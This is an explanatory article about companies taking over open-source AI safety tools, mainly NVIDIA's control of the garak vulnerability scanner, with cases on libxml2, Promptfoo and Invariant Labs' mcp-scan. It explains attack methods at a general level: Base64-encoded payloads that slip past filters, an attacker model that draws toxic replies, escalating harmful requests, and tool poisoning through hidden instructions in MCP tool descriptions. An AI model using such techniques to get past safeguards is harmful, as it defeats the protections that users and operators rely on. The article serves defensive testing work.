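# When companies take over academic and single-author AI safety tools

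## How AI safety tools are maintained, and what a company takes over

AI safety tools are programs that test AI systems for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, or block such behaviour while a system is running. Many are open source, so anyone may read, use and change the code. Some began as the work of one researcher or a small university group before a company took them over. The best-known case is garak, which searches language models for weaknesses. In November 2024 its code, hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub, moved from the personal account of its author, Leon Derczynski, to the account of the chip maker NVIDIA.

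In a handoff, control of a tool passes from its first author or group to another organization. This includes control of the tool's repository (the store of its code and history), its releases and its direction. A handoff can be a rescue, in which a company takes over a tool that a busy academic has neglected. Whether it is one depends on how much work the tool needs and who was doing that work before.

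### What the tools do, and why they age

garak is a vulnerability scanner, a program that sends many test inputs to a system and reports which ones expose a weakness. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, describe how a run works. A connector, which they call a generator, links the scanner to the model under test. Probes then send it prompts, up to thousands in a run, and each probe aims at a single kind of failure, such as writing malware or recommending software packages that do not exist. Detectors score the replies, and the run ends in a report. Other open-source scanners do similar work, among them Giskard and PyRIT, which *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) compared with garak.

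Guardrails are filters around a running model that stop harmful inputs or outputs. garak connects to one of these, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, so a tester can compare how a model performs with more and less protection. Evaluation libraries run models on sets of tasks and score the answers. Audit libraries such as AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn check whether a system treats groups of people unequally. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) used a broader definition, counting any "software, services, frameworks, and other artifacts" that auditors use. They found 390 tools, of which only 98 had a GitHub repository. Maintenance is mainly a concern for tools with repositories, since something like a white paper doesn't need new releases.

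Code that tests AI models goes out of date quickly, partly because vendors retire the models. A scanner usually sends its requests to a model on the vendor's servers, through an interface called an API. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) points out that programmers can keep an old copy of a software library for years, but nobody outside the vendor can keep a retired model. Vendors give between two weeks' and a year's notice, and every request to the model fails from the shutdown date. Kim searched GitHub for code changes that moved a program off a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model, and estimates that 82% of them came after the shutdown. Popular projects were as late as obscure ones. A late change doesn't always mean that the program broke in use. Two people checked a sample of the late changes by hand, and judged 40% to be repairs of a live fault and 45% to be planned changes with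 no mention of breakage.

Kim studied applications in general, and safety tools may do better or worse. The typical repair was small, with a median of six added lines in programs that only sent prompts, but somebody still has to notice the fault and have the right to publish the correction. In about 8% of the genuine cases, the failure was silent because the program caught the error and returned an empty or canned answer. A scanner that did this would be worse than one that crashed, because an empty answer contains nothing harmful and a crude detector could score it as a pass.

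Dependencies, the outside libraries a program relies on, change too, and *PyPackIT* (2025), a paper on tools for research software, treats keeping up with them as a continuing part of maintenance. Vendors also update their models while people are using them, sometimes from one day to the next, and train them against known attacks. Researchers who publish a new attack often release code that fits only their own experiment, and Derczynski and colleagues report that much of it needs significant modification before it runs against other models. Some detectors become outdated too. The simplest ones in garak look for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken", which catch one known trick but miss later ones. So a scanner that nobody updates for a year may still run and produce reports, and the reports may even look better, because vendors have fixed the particular weaknesses it tests for.

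### Who does the work

Universities offer little reward for maintaining software. Maintenance may eventually bring a program more citations, but according to *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025), it earns far less credit than a new paper, which reduces the motivation to do it. Grants don't solve this because they tend to be short. *PyPackIT* lists short-term funding, small teams and high turnover among the obstacles to maintenance, and a doctoral student who wrote half of a tool will normally leave in a few years.

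Scientific open-source projects had about an 8% lower risk of abandonment than other projects of similar size and age, according to *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned Than One Might Think* (Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2025). The study followed 18,247 scientific projects and counted one as abandoned after six months without a commit, a recorded change to the code. Code for a single publication lasted 3.94 years on average, and general scientific infrastructure lasted 7.44. Scientific projects with academics among their core authors had an 8% higher risk of abandonment than those without. The study is of limited help with single-author tools, the most fragile kind, because it included only projects with at least three authors and more than 300 commits.

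Companies that use a tool do not necessarily pay for it either. The clearest example from outside AI is libxml2, a library for reading XML, a common format for structured text. Apple, Google and Microsoft all build it into their products. *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (Brockmeier, 2025) traces its history from 2000, when Daniel Veillard released it for the GNOME desktop. By 2017 Nick Wellnhofer was doing much of the work, though Veillard still published the releases. Wellnhofer lived partly on the bounties that Google pays for finding security flaws. When the bounties shrank, he resigned, writing in July 2021 that he saw "no way to obtain a minimal level of funding anymore" (Wellnhofer, 2021, *Stepping down*). He returned in 2022 with the support of a $10,000 donation from Google. By mid-2025 the project had received about $11,000 in total.

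In May 2025 Wellnhofer, unpaid again and spending several hours a week on security reports, stopped honouring embargoes, the customary agreements to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. He would publish reports at once and fix the flaws when he had time. The following month, Coopersmith (2025), in *5 security issues disclosed in libxml2*, described the purpose as letting people other than the maintainer help. Michael Catanzaro, a GNOME contributor, feared that attackers would use the published flaws, and thought that the wealthy companies should supply maintainers. Wellnhofer was harsher, saying that the library had never been good enough for browsers and operating systems and that the companies should not have used it in them. Brockmeier finds that hard to reconcile with the project's early advertising of its quality, but agrees that the companies have neglected its upkeep since.

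Wellnhofer announced in September 2025 that he was leaving, and a notice in the repository soon declared libxml2 "unmaintained", as Linuxiac's *Libxml2 Becomes Officially Unmaintained After Maintainer Steps Down* reported. By 9 December it had two new maintainers, one of whom, Iván Chavero, told a mailing list that they were trying to steer it "in a more positive direction". They are again volunteers, according to the project's security notice, which asks anyone who badly needs a fix to write one. Years of heavy commercial use had brought the library only one sizeable donation. The version released on 1 September 2026 fixed a batch of security flaws, including eight listed in Bonaccorso's *Vulnerabilities fixed in libxml2-2.15.4* (2026).

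### What can change hands

A maintainer is a person who can accept changes to a project and publish its releases. This power is one part of control over a tool, and each part can be transferred separately.

| What moves | What its new holder can do |
|---|---|
| The author's working time | Pay for more of it, or direct it to other tasks |
| The repository | Decide who may merge changes, meaning accept them into the official code |
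| The package name | Decide what code users receive when they install or update the tool under that name |
| The trademark | Stop rival versions from using the name |
| The copyright | Issue later versions under different terms, if it covers the whole code |
| The paying customers | Collect the revenue, and shape the tool around what they ask for |

libxml2 came apart along these lines. Wellnhofer took his working time to libxml2 Enterprise Edition, a version that he sells through his firm aevum, while the original repository and its releases stayed with GNOME. His version is a fork, a separately developed copy of a project. The right to fork gives users a way out when they distrust an owner, provided that someone is willing to maintain the copy.

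How much a company needs to acquire depends on the licence. A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 (garak's) or MIT (libxml2's), lets anyone build closed products on the code, so a company can profit from a tool without asking its author or helping to maintain it. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a derivative to keep it under the same terms, so a company can't sell a closed version. Some readers of Brockmeier's article argued that copyleft would have saved libxml2, either by keeping large companies away or by making them share their fixes. Another reader, comex, replied that the common copyleft licences don't require anyone to send fixes back to the original project, and gave Apple's copy of libxml2 as an example. Apple publishes that code, although the MIT licence does not require it to. The copy differs from the three-year-old version it is based on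 by 448 kilobytes of changes, most of them unexplained, which a struggling maintainer could hardly sort through.

A company can also use an open-core model, offering a free version of a tool alongside a paid product built on it. This model can fund steady work on the free version, but it gives the company a reason to keep the most valuable features in the paid product.

Companies reach these positions in different ways. In an author hire, the company employs the author and takes on the tool as a result, as happened with garak. It gets the author's working time first, and may get the repository and the package name later or never. In an acquisition, the company buys the firm that owns the tool, along with its name, its customers and whatever copyright it holds. Promptfoo, a testing tool for applications built on language models, was acquired this way. A company can also build a product on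 the tool while the author keeps control and continues to maintain it. For a permissively licensed tool, this option costs the company least, at least until the author stops maintaining it.

### Judging gain and cost

A handoff to a company is meant to improve maintenance, which can be judged by releases, responses to issues (the bug reports and requests that users file) and the number of active maintainers. None of these is enough alone. In April 2021, a libxml2 user complained that the project had gone almost 18 months without a release, although developers had written many fixes in that time. Someone counting only commits would have missed this problem. The number of maintainers matters because one person's departure can stop a small project, and Malviya Thakur and colleagues found that projects with more core authors lasted longer. But several maintainers protect a project less if one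 company employs them all, because a single budget decision can remove them.

A takeover may make a tool less open. Openness is the freedom to read, use, change and redistribute the tool, and to help decide its direction. The licence mostly determines the first four freedoms, but openness also depends on whether the owner reserves features for a paid version and who can merge changes. An owner can keep a permissive licence for years while allowing only its own employees to merge changes.

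Neutrality is harder to observe. A neutral tool treats all vendors' models and products alike in its coverage, its defaults and its reported results. Coverage means which vendors' systems the tool can reach, and anyone can check that in the code. Defaults are what the tool does when the user chooses nothing, such as which attacks it runs or which company's model it uses to grade the answers. They matter because many users never change them. Bias in the results would be the most serious failing, and it takes the most work to establish because someone has to run the same tests on several vendors' systems and check the scores by other means.

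A handoff counts as a rescue only if the project was already abandoned, meaning its maintainers had stopped work and nobody had replaced them, or was demonstrably close to that point. The way to check is to look at the project's activity in the year before the company took control. If the maintainers were still publishing regular releases and answering issues, the company may have improved the tool, but it didn't rescue it.

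The six-month threshold that Malviya Thakur and colleagues used is a reasonable first check, and their findings held when they lengthened it to as much as two years. It can mislead in both directions, as they partly acknowledge. A finished program that needs no changes looks abandoned. libxml2 would have counted as active throughout the autumn of 2025, even though it was marked unmaintained in its own repository, because new maintainers arrived less than three months after the September release. Commit counts should therefore be considered alongside what maintainers say about their project and who was paying them, since activity in the year before a handoff can come from the future owner's employees.

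## How garak moved from a university researcher to NVIDIA

Leon Derczynski wrote garak in the spring of 2023, during a sabbatical from his university post. Anyone can still install it for free with a single command, but NVIDIA now holds the repository, employs the people who have done most of the work, and has built a product on it. The handoff happened in stages, and NVIDIA staff worked on the tool for months before the repository moved.

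### From an attack to a failure rate

Derczynski and colleagues modelled garak on Nmap, a program that finds the devices and services on a computer network by sending packets of data and analysing the responses. garak sends prompts instead of packets. Its generators can wrap any system that takes in text and returns text, including a commercial model, a model on the user's own machine, or a complete chatbot with filters around it.

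A test with "encoding", one of the older probes, starts with a payload, a piece of text that the tester hopes to slip past the model's defences. Safety CLI, a security service for Python packages, reproduces early release notes that mention slurs and snippets of code for attacking web pages as payloads. The probe rewrites the payload in an encoding such as Base64 or MIME. The result looks like gibberish to a person, and a filter that searches prompts for the slur in plain text will miss it, but many models can decode it. The generator sends each prompt to the target ten times by default, since a language model can answer differently each time. A detector then searches every reply for the decoded text.

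garak prints one line of results for each detector. In NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the introductory guide in the repository (its README), one such result is 840/840, which means that garak collected 840 replies and found nothing wrong with any of them. At ten replies per prompt, that is 84 prompts. If the model had decoded the payload in 42 of the replies, the line would read 798/840, and garak would mark the test as failed, with a failure rate of 5%. A single bad reply is enough for a fail.

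A low failure rate on these tests doesn't necessarily mean a model is safe. In the same guide, ChatGPT does much worse on the encoding tests than text-babbage-001, an older and weaker OpenAI model that failed on only two of the encodings, probably because it couldn't decode most of the payloads and so couldn't repeat them. garak also has a dummy generator, for testing the scanner itself, that returns an empty string to every prompt. It fails only the tests that require an answer, as would a connection that broke without reporting an error.

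The harness runs the tests. By default it goes through every probe in the collection and passes the replies to the detectors that the probe's author chose. The detector for made-up software packages looks up each package the model recommended in a public index such as PyPI, the main one for Python, and counts a hit if the package isn't there. Detecting toxic language requires a trained classifier. Version 0.10.0, from 2024, added a detector that uses another language model to judge the reply. Users can also switch on "buffs", which alter the prompts before they reach the target, for example by paraphrasing them or by translating them into another language and back.

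Most probes send a fixed list of prompts. The atkgen probe instead uses a small language model as the attacker, which writes each message in response to the target's last one. The developers trained this model on conversations in which earlier attackers had drawn toxic replies from a model, and they still label atkgen a prototype.

The final report lists the probes with the highest failure rates first. It can group probes under several published lists of risks, such as the Top 10 for language models from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. Derczynski and colleagues warn that different groupings of the same run can give different headline results.

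Since generators, probes and detectors are separate plugins, an outsider can add an attack or support for a vendor without understanding the rest of the code. But each plugin needs upkeep. The OpenAI generator accepts only model names on a built-in list, which it uses to select the right OpenAI interface. Somebody has to extend the list when OpenAI releases a new kind of model, and garak's release notes from 2023 and 2024 record several such updates.

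### From sabbatical project to NVIDIA repository

Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data about open-source projects, dates the garak repository to 10 May 2023. Derczynski published the first release on 13 June. Accounts differ on where he spent the sabbatical. The IT University of Copenhagen (ITU), where he was an associate professor, reported in September 2024 that he developed garak "during his sabbatical at ITU". Another account places him at the University of Washington, which the garak paper lists among his affiliations. Washington is more likely, and ITU may have meant that he was on sabbatical from ITU.

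NVIDIA's connection with the project may go back to the end of 2023. The release notes for version 0.9.0.10, in the copy kept by Safety CLI, include a holiday greeting, the announcement of a generator for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, and thanks to Erick Galinkin for contributing. By June 2024, when the garak paper came out, three of its five authors were at NVIDIA: Galinkin, Derczynski and Jeffrey Martin. The other two were Subho Majumdar of the company vijil and Nanna Inie of ITU. So NVIDIA hired Derczynski within about a year of the first release, and possibly well before that.

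He kept his academic post when he took the job, at least at first. The ITU article still called him an associate professor who was "also employed" at NVIDIA, where he now maintained garak with a team. The repository was still in his personal account at that point, so NVIDIA was already paying for most of the work on a tool it did not formally control.

The repository moved to NVIDIA's account in November 2024. Little changed for users except the repository's address, and the README explained how to point existing copies of the code to the new one. In December the README still gave Derczynski's own contact address at garak.ai for questions. The 2026 edition of NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, published with version 0.15.0, gives an NVIDIA address instead, but its copyright line still names only Derczynski. That line may not reflect who owns the newer code, since employers commonly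 own what their staff write at work.

The project also kept its own website, where Derczynski and colleagues state that garak is "currently backed by NVIDIA and will continue to be", but that it doesn't get a homepage on NVIDIA's site because it is research-led. They say that both NVIDIA and the community update garak. The promise of continued backing is the clearest public commitment to the tool's future, but it includes no details about how long the support will last or how many people it will pay for. The project's stated purpose has stayed the same. Derczynski told ITU in 2024 that he wanted to raise the "security poverty line", a minimum standard of protection that even poorly funded organizations could reach, and the website still gives that as the aim.

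In a January 2025 announcement, NVIDIA called the tool "NVIDIA Garak" and credited its development to the NVIDIA Research team. That fairly described who was working on it by then, but NVIDIA did not mention that a university researcher had started it.

### How the licence changed

Derczynski first released garak under the GPL, a copyleft licence. By June 2024 he had switched to Apache 2.0, which is permissive. He made the change within about a year of the first release and before the repository moved, but it isn't clear whether he had joined NVIDIA by then. The reason is also unclear, because the README gives the new licence without explaining the change.

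To relicense the program, Derczynski would have needed the agreement of anyone else whose GPL contributions were still in it, or would have had to replace their work. The README does not mention any such agreement. He would probably have had few people to ask, as the early release notes name only a handful of outside contributors. One wrote the code that lets users send their findings to the AI Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue, and another corrected the documentation.

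Under the GPL, NVIDIA could have tested its own models with garak but not sold a closed version of it. The change to Apache 2.0 let NVIDIA put garak inside a product under its own licence. Every other company gained the same freedom, and according to the project's website, "many companies have built successful products on garak". Under either licence, nobody can withdraw the permission for versions already published.

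### What maintenance gained

garak had frequent releases from the start. The version numbers ran from 0.9 in June 2023 to 0.9.0.10 at around the end of the year, which suggests about ten updates in six months. They reached 0.9.0.16 and then 0.10.0 before the repository moved. Since the move the numbers have climbed faster, with version 0.12.0 in July 2025, 0.14.0 in February 2026 and 0.17.0 on 9 September 2026. Much of this comes from a new way of counting, as a typical release now raises the second number where it used to raise the fourth. The numbers leave little room for a long gap in any of these periods.

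One person, almost certainly Derczynski, made most of the commits to garak. Ecosyste.ms counts 1,287 commits by 28 people and gives the project a development distribution score of 0.264. The score is one minus the share of commits made by the most active person, so that person made about 74% of them, or 947. The other 27 people made 340 between them, fewer than 13 each on average.

It's unclear which period these figures cover. Ecosyste.ms updated its record of garak in May 2025, but its commit count ends at a commit identified only by a code, with no date. AppSecSanta, a directory of security tools, counted more than 3,500 commits and 71 contributors in February 2026. If both counts were right and the first was current in May 2025, the team would have made over 2,200 commits in nine months, far more than in the previous two years. More likely, the Ecosyste.ms count is older than its record,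 or the two sites count differently. The score is best read as a description of garak's early life, when it was nearly a one-person project.

Release notes allow a cleaner comparison because they list who made each change. Safety CLI reproduces the notes for version 0.10.0, the last main release before the move. SourceForge (2025), which hosts copies of open-source software, has the notes for version 0.12.0.

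| Author of the change | Version 0.10.0, before the move | Version 0.12.0, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Derczynski (NVIDIA) | 32 | 8 |
| Martin (NVIDIA) | 12 | 8 |
| Galinkin (NVIDIA) | 2 | 1 |
| Everyone else | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 50 | 24 |

The three NVIDIA employees made 92% of the changes in the earlier release and 71% in the later one. Derczynski's share fell from 64% to 33%, and Martin made as many changes as he did in the later release. That is a real improvement for a project that had relied heavily on its founder, although two releases are a small sample and the count gives a missing line break the same weight as a new detector. The figures are weaker evidence that the project has become more independent of NVIDIA. Three people who were new to the project made the other seven changes in version 0.12.0, and some of them may also work for NVIDIA, since the release notes don't give their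 employers.

The number of open issues is a poor guide to how well the team was coping, because a large part of the backlog was Derczynski's own to-do list. Ecosyste.ms recorded 351 open issues in May 2025, including pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting a decision). Ecosyste.ms' *NVIDIA/garak issues and pull requests*, which covers part of the first months after the move, lists 50 issues, not counting pull requests. Derczynski had opened 36 of them, many of which were ideas for new probes or for changes to the program's structure. People outside the core team had opened 11, six of which were already closed.

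Some of the requests on his list can be traced to a result. Early in 2025 he asked for support for Python 3.13, then the newest version of the language garak is written in, and version 0.12.0 included Martin's work on it. The same release added a routine that automatically closes inactive issues and pull requests unless they are marked high priority. A lower count of open issues and pull requests after July 2025 would therefore not prove that anybody had answered more of them.

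Activity did not jump when the repository moved to NVIDIA. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single series, so the latest number is a rough measure of a project's total activity. For garak, the series reached about 970 in the eighteen months before the move, or about 54 a month. By July 2025 it had reached 1,278, or about 41 a month since the move. A mature program needs fewer structural changes than a new one, so the slower pace is not a sign of decline. But whatever NVIDIA contributed to maintenance came from hiring Derczynski and assigning colleagues to work with him, and most of that had happened before November 2024.

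Development has continued in more recent releases. According to AppSecSanta, version 0.14.1 added confidence intervals to the failure rates. These are important because the rates are often based on a few hundred replies per model, and the intervals help users tell a real difference between two models from chance. The documentation has had less attention. Between December 2024 and version 0.15.0, the README's table of probe families grew from 20 entries to 21, while AppSecSanta counted more than 50 probe modules. Both versions of the table omit a family of probes that hide instructions inside documents, although it was already present in version 0.10.0.

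It's impossible to know how much of this growth NVIDIA caused, because interest in attacks on language models rose everywhere in these years and a popular scanner would have attracted contributors under any owner. Still, three paid developers are more than most academic projects ever have, and the later releases include tedious but necessary maintenance that volunteers often put off, such as supporting new versions of Python.

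### NeMo Auditor and the free version

By August 2025 NVIDIA was offering NeMo Auditor, a product that runs garak's tests as a service inside a company's own systems. NVIDIA distributed it as a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. According to NVIDIA's catalogue page *NeMo Auditor*, as it stood in December 2025, any use in production required a licence for NVIDIA AI Enterprise, NVIDIA's paid software subscription. The same condition applied to the August version. In both cases NVIDIA described the product as early access, with limited support.

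This is an open-core arrangement, but NVIDIA doesn't seem to have reserved the tests for paying customers. NVIDIA's *Release 25.12.0*, the notes for the December version, announced a new probe that starts with a harmless version of a request and builds up to the harmful one. Auditor got the probe by updating its built-in copy of garak to version 0.13.2, so the free tool had it too. Auditor does come with a default selection of probes chosen by NVIDIA, whereas garak on its own runs every probe unless the user narrows the selection.

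In 2026 NVIDIA also released the surrounding software as open source. NVIDIA's *v0.1.0* (2026), dated 20 May, describes the first public version of the NeMo Platform, a collection of tools for building and testing AI agents that could already run garak audits. NVIDIA added Auditor as a plugin a month later, according to its *v0.2.0* (2026). The project's README, NVIDIA's *NeMo Platform*, lists Auditor as a component and gives the platform's licence as Apache 2.0. The container may still require a paid licence, but companies can now get much the same function without paying.

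Auditor mostly makes garak more convenient to use. NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Scanning*, the guide to the plugin, explains that a user describes the model to be tested, saves a configuration with the chosen probes and detectors, and then runs the audit. The plugin passes the job to the user's separately installed copy of garak, and the results come back in garak's usual report formats. The plugin's main technical contribution is a connection to the platform's gateway, which keeps the user's accounts with different model providers in one place. Someone with a little programming experience could do all of this with garak alone, but it would take more setup.

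The first open version of the platform ran only on a single machine. NVIDIA described running it across many machines as a future feature for enterprise use, a sign that it might withhold some features from the open version. The platform has since become NeMo Helix, which NVIDIA's *NeMo Helix* describes as open source and able to run on Kubernetes, the standard system for managing programs across a group of computers. The same page lists the auditing component simply as "garak".

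For most of a year, companies that wanted NVIDIA's packaged version for production had to pay, while garak stayed free and complete. The loss of openness has been small so far. The public figures don't rule out a less visible harm, which is that NVIDIA's engineers may have spent time on the platform that they would otherwise have spent on garak. NVIDIA also packages garak for another of its products, NeMo Evaluator, which adds to the maintenance work. But having garak in two products gives NVIDIA a reason to keep it working.

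### Who decides, and whose models garak can test

NVIDIA has controlled who can merge changes to garak since November 2024. According to Ecosyste.ms, the repository has a file that assigns reviewers to parts of the code, but no governance document. Such a document would normally set out how people become maintainers and how maintainers settle disagreements. Outsiders can propose any change, but they have no formal say in what happens to it.

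The core team's proposals moved faster than those from outside. The Ecosyste.ms listing from early 2025 contains 33 pull requests. Derczynski, Martin and Galinkin had opened 22, and all but two were closed, which on GitHub can mean accepted or rejected. Other people had opened 11, of which five were closed. Some of the six still open were only days old, and newcomers' code takes longer to review. One of the six, an update to the wording of a prompt, appeared in version 0.12.0 several months later. These figures are consistent with a small team that reviews outside work when it can, and they don't show that NVIDIA was turning people away.

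Garak was no more open to outsiders before the move. While the repository was in Derczynski's personal account, he alone decided who could merge changes. NVIDIA then took over that control, which hardly changed the users' position. The paperwork for contributors may have changed, however. In early 2025 Derczynski opened an issue about the handling of a contributor licence agreement (CLA), which sets the legal terms on which people give their code to a project. Some CLAs allow the owner to relicense contributions later without asking again. It would be useful to know whether garak's does, because the project's licence has already changed once.

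garak supports models from many vendors besides NVIDIA. The guide published with version 0.15.0 has instructions for OpenAI, Cohere, Groq, Replicate and Hugging Face, and for Amazon's Bedrock service, which gives access to models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and others. AppSecSanta counted 23 types of connection in February 2026. Users can also connect garak to almost any other web service by writing a short configuration file. The example scans in the guide use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, but none from NVIDIA.

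NVIDIA's paid staff routinely work on garak's connectors for the company's own systems, while connectors for some competitors depend on volunteers. In version 0.10.0, Derczynski added support for image models on NIM, NVIDIA's system for serving models, while outside contributors supplied the connectors for Microsoft's Azure and for Ollama, a program for running models locally. In version 0.12.0, Galinkin added the first audio probes and a connector for an audio model on NIM. At the time of the early 2025 listing, an outsider's connector for IBM's watsonx had been waiting for 19 days, and one for OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, had been waiting for about a month. The pattern isn't strict, since Derczynski also updated the OpenAI connector in version 0.10.0, and the project hasn't excluded anybody. The same was true before the repository moved, when Derczynski already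 worked for NVIDIA.

### Why this was not a rescue

In the year before November 2024, garak had regular releases, a published paper, and a final version with 50 listed changes, so it was active by any reasonable threshold. This activity alone doesn't show whether garak would have stayed active without NVIDIA, which was paying the main developers for at least part of that year. If garak had been failing before the company hired Derczynski, the hire would have rescued it, and the later move would have been a formality.

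In garak's first six months, in 2023, Derczynski released a series of new versions, wrote a reference guide, and added new kinds of attack. Other people were already contributing code. The tool was about a year old when the garak paper listed him as an NVIDIA employee, and nothing in the release notes suggests that he had lost interest or run out of time.

NVIDIA may still have kept garak from being abandoned later. One person had made about three quarters of its commits, and he had written it during a sabbatical. Once he returned to a full teaching load, he might well have slowed down by 2025, just as the number of models and attacks to keep up with was growing. This is plausible, and it's the best reason to think the handoff helped garak, but it is a guess. Several companies were building products on garak, and one of them might have hired him or paid for the work instead.

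garak is better described as an author hire that strengthened a healthy project. NVIDIA gave Derczynski paid time and at least two regular colleagues, and he now does a smaller share of the work than he did. The core developers all had the same employer when they last listed their affiliations, however, and if NVIDIA withdrew them, anyone who forked garak would need to find the equivalent of three salaries.

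## Other safety tools that passed to companies

NVIDIA gained control of garak by hiring its author. OpenAI, Snyk, Snowflake and Protect AI each gained a safety tool by buying the start-up that owned it. The buyer in such a sale usually wants the tool for its own product, and the free version may then lose its developers' attention or come with new conditions.

### Promptfoo and OpenAI

A developer using Promptfoo writes a list of test prompts, runs them against several models from the command line, and compares the answers side by side. Promptfoo can also attack an application with hostile inputs, much as garak does, and review proposed code changes for security problems that involve language models.

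Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, they recall that they set out to make testing more systematic, and soon concluded that security and safety risks were what most often stopped large businesses from releasing AI products. By the time they sold the company, it had 23 staff. By the founders' count, more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, with 130,000 active each month. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company had raised $23.6 million, including $18.4 million the previous July.

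Promptfoo was not an academic project, and it was still in active development shortly before its sale. A version from 24 November 2025 added support for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, through Anthropic's own service and through Google's and Amazon's clouds (*github promptfoo/promptfoo promptfoo-v0.119.12*, 2025). Another version, released on 12 January 2026, eight weeks before the sale, added connections to two more services, QuiverAI and Cloudflare's AI gateway (*github promptfoo/promptfoo 0.120.12*, 2026).

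OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo. It did not disclose the terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). OpenAI (2026) planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents, so that anyone building an agent there could run security tests on it. Frontier would also keep records of the tests to help businesses show that they had followed legal and internal rules.

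OpenAI, the buyer, said it would continue building the open-source project with Promptfoo's team but didn't mention other vendors' models. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote that Promptfoo would "continue to support a diverse range of providers and models" and promised to keep serving existing customers. Neither statement included a time period or a number of staff.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo has probably closed. In March both parties described it as subject to the usual closing conditions, but by April Promptfoo's developers had added a notice to its README that it was "now part of OpenAI". The tool kept its MIT licence. Users could still install it with one command and run tests on their own machines, and the only credential they needed was a key from the vendor of the model they wanted to test. The README still listed Anthropic, Amazon's Bedrock and Ollama among the options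 for comparison.

Development of Promptfoo also seems to have continued. Its repository had 8,187 commits in April, and a user's copy had 8,699 in August. Some of the 512 extra commits may be the user's own, but most probably came from OpenAI's version, because people seldom add hundreds of commits to a personal copy.

It's harder to tell whether OpenAI is keeping up support for its competitors' models. A vendor's name in the README shows only that nobody has removed the connection. A better test would be whether Promptfoo takes longer to support new models from Anthropic and Google than it did in 2025. The answer matters to competitors as well as ordinary users, because the repository's description lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as users.

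### Invariant Labs and Snyk

The sale of Invariant Labs comes closest to a company taking over academic work. Its founders spun the company off from the Swiss university ETH Zurich in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). The security company Snyk bought it in June 2025 for an undisclosed price. Snyk Labs (2025) credited the team with AgentDojo, a test of how well AI agents resist attacks, which had won first prize in the SafeBench competition.

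The firm had made several tools. Guardrails checks an agent's actions against the developer's rules, Gateway intercepts the traffic between an agent and its model, and Explorer shows a record of what the agent did. A fourth, mcp-scan, has the best-documented history. It checks connections that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving AI systems access to outside tools and data.

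An MCP server offers an agent a set of tools, such as one for reading email, and describes each in ordinary language. The agent learns how to use the tools by reading these descriptions, so an attacker can hide instructions in the text, which is called tool poisoning. mcp-scan finds the configuration files on a user's machine, connects to the servers listed there, collects the tool descriptions and checks them for hidden instructions. It also keeps a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each description. If a server's owner later changes the description of a tool that had looked safe, the hash no longer matches and mcp-scan reports the change.

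According to Ecosyste.ms, the mcp-scan repository dates to 7 April 2025, eleven weeks before Snyk announced the purchase. It was too young to count as abandoned by the six-month threshold that Malviya Thakur and colleagues used. Its makers were also active, and had just publicized a weakness in GitHub's MCP server. Snyk cited that work as a sign of their standing in the field.

In its announcement, Snyk did not promise to keep any of the tools free or open source. It focused on what Invariant's methods would add to its commercial platform. Snyk had previously bought DeepCode, another spin-off from the same university. DeepCode's team became the core of a code-analysis product that Snyk says is worth more than $100 million.

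In January 2026, seven months after the sale, mcp-scan still carried Invariant's name, and anyone could run it with a single command and no account. By early April, Snyk had renamed it Agent Scan and moved it to Snyk's GitHub account. Ecosyste.ms lists the same repository ID under the new name, so Agent Scan is the original project rather than a copy.

By May, Snyk was telling users to sign up and get a personal token before scanning. The program sends the names and descriptions of a user's tools to a server for part of the analysis. It also did this in January, but the server was then Invariant's, the program attached an anonymous ID to the scans, and users could opt out of sending that information. The token ties scans to an account, which Snyk can close. Snyk also warns that it will block anyone who uses the standard service for large-scale scanning.

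A second loss is mcp-scan's proxy mode. In January, this mode could watch an agent's tool calls as they happened and block any that contained a password or broke a rule, and it ran entirely on the user's machine. Snyk's instructions from May don't mention it. They describe a different kind of continuous monitoring, in which Agent Scan runs in the background and reports to Snyk's commercial platform. Businesses have to contact Snyk to set this up.

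The licence is still Apache 2.0, but it covers only the program that users download. Anyone could fork that program and remove the request for a token. The fork would then lose the checks that run on Snyk's server, which provide much of the scanner's usefulness. Its maintainers could build their own server, because the program has a setting for sending the checks to a different address, but that would be far more work than copying a repository.

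In May, Snyk let outsiders report bugs but not contribute code. Invariant had set the same rule in its README in January, explaining that its team was concentrating on stable releases. Snyk gave no reason. The repository had a new guide for contributors by August, so Snyk may have relaxed the rule.

The sale looks much better on maintenance. Ecosyste.ms counted 595 commits by late August 2026, 426 of them from the previous year. Seventeen people made those 426, and the most active made about a third of them, compared with about three quarters in garak's early life. Judging by their usernames and partly hidden email addresses, the four people who proposed the most changes all work for Snyk.

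Snyk published version 0.6.0 in August 2026. The scanner now also covers agent skills, which are packaged instructions that teach an agent a new task. It asks for permission before starting each MCP server on the user's machine. This matters because a scan runs whatever commands the configuration file contains, which a malicious server could exploit.

Guardrails may have had less attention. SourcePulse's *invariant by invariantlabs-ai* lists Guardrails' latest commit as three months old, with no pull requests in the preceding month. However, the page is undated, so this quiet period may have come before the sale.

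### TruLens and Snowflake

TruLens scores the answers of applications built on language models. One of its tests measures groundedness, or how well the documents an application retrieves support its answers. A low score means the model may have made something up.

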